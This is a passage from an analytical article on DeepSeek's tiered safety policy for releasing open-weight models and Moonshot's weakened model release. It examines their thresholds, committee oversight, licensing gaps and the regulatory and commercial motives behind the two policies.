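The drawback is that the limit rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Suppose DeepSeek used the same hacking test as Moonshot and its new model scored 75 percent. If the best open model scored 33 percent, DeepSeek's would be at least L2 and need the committee's approval. After Moonshot published an open model that scored 81 percent, the same DeepSeek model would fall into L1, even though it would be no less useful to an attacker.

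If every laboratory followed this rule, each could use the standard procedure to publish a model slightly weaker than the current leading model. The leading model would face closer review under L2, but only if its developer had a similar policy and applied it well. One careless release would lower the requirements for every other laboratory. The limit for L3 also moves, because it depends on what OpenAI, Anthropic and others offer through their interfaces.

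DeepSeek has partly anticipated this. Its assessors must record both a model's *marginal* contribution to a risk, meaning what it adds to existing tools, and its *cumulative* contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution should catch a series of releases that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last. The red lines are also meant to stay fixed as rivals improve. But the policy requires a red-line analysis only at L2 and above, so a model that adds little to what rivals have already released may never get one.

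Much therefore depends on DeepSeek's own judgement. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on experts, sets no fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish the full analysis of a safety margin. Two experts could disagree about whether a model is comfortably below a red line, and outsiders could not check who was right. 程 also asks how anyone will quantify the margin. Western developers' policies often have the same weakness, because their limits rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

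The ethics committee that supervises this work has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. DeepSeek has separated the staff who test models from those who manage releases, which should make it easier to report bad news. But the committee that decides also includes managers and product staff, who will be well aware of what a delay costs.

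DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with each new model. The card will describe the model, state which risks DeepSeek assessed, summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain why the company decided to release the model. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, its new models will add to the nine releases that SemiAnalysis counted as having a safety result at launch.

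DeepSeek has few options after it publishes a model. It will follow public reports about its models and accept complaints. 程 also writes that the licence and terms of use will cover the harms in the policy. This is hard to reconcile with the MIT licence on most of DeepSeek's open models, which allows use for any purpose. The company would need separate terms or a different licence, and neither would deter criminals.

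### Why the companies are doing this now

No Chinese rule requires a developer to sort its models into three tiers or to remove hacking material from their training. In that sense, both companies acted voluntarily. Moonshot also accepted a lower score in a market where developers advertise high ones, which suggests its concern was at least partly genuine.

The clearest sign of official influence on DeepSeek is its AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee, whose name uses the terminology of the state's rules on ethics review. The general rules of 2023 require such a committee to have at least seven members, with a chair and deputies, and DeepSeek's follows this structure. The rules also require members from outside the organisation, while the Chinese accounts of DeepSeek's committee mention outsiders only as occasional guests. DeepSeek probably had to set up such a committee, but giving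 it a veto over the release of weights seems to have been the company's own idea.

Evidence that officials asked for the release limits themselves is much weaker. Moonshot released its weakened model a week after the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of malicious-code technology, but the published draft came too late to explain the choice of training material, which the company had to make before training. Moonshot may have known about the proposal beforehand, since the ministry had been consulting companies for months, though the reports of those meetings name Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

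DeepSeek's list of risks appears to follow European rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to examine four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek uses the same term and almost the same list. The duties behind the code also apply to open models that are powerful enough, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Concordia AI, DeepSeek's chosen tester, says the EU's AI Office selected it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators.

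A policy that European customers and regulators recognise would help DeepSeek sell its services in Europe, and it may also help attract investors. On 19 November Yicai ran a headline about 31 backers of a DeepSeek funding round on the scale of 100 billion yuan, but put a question mark after the claim that the deal was done. Sarah Sun believes American laboratories publish risk reports partly to raise money. If she is right, a Chinese laboratory seeking that much capital has the same reason to publish them.

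Competitors had also just made caution more respectable. Yicai reports that OpenAI said in November it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. DeepSeek could present its tiers as a way to be careful while staying open.

A commercial motive is also possible. DeepSeek may consider a model too dangerous to release for download but safe enough to offer through its API, where it can filter requests and charge for them. ChinaTechNews warns that foreign users could find the best models restricted to hosted access. A developer that wanted to stop giving away its most valuable product could cite L3 as the reason, and outsiders who cannot see the safety analysis would have trouble telling whether the motive was safety or revenue.

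Yicai doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises when these conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy creates such a conflict mainly at L2, where a model would be the world's best publicly downloadable model. The committee would have to be willing to block publication even though it would bring DeepSeek attention, users and national prestige.
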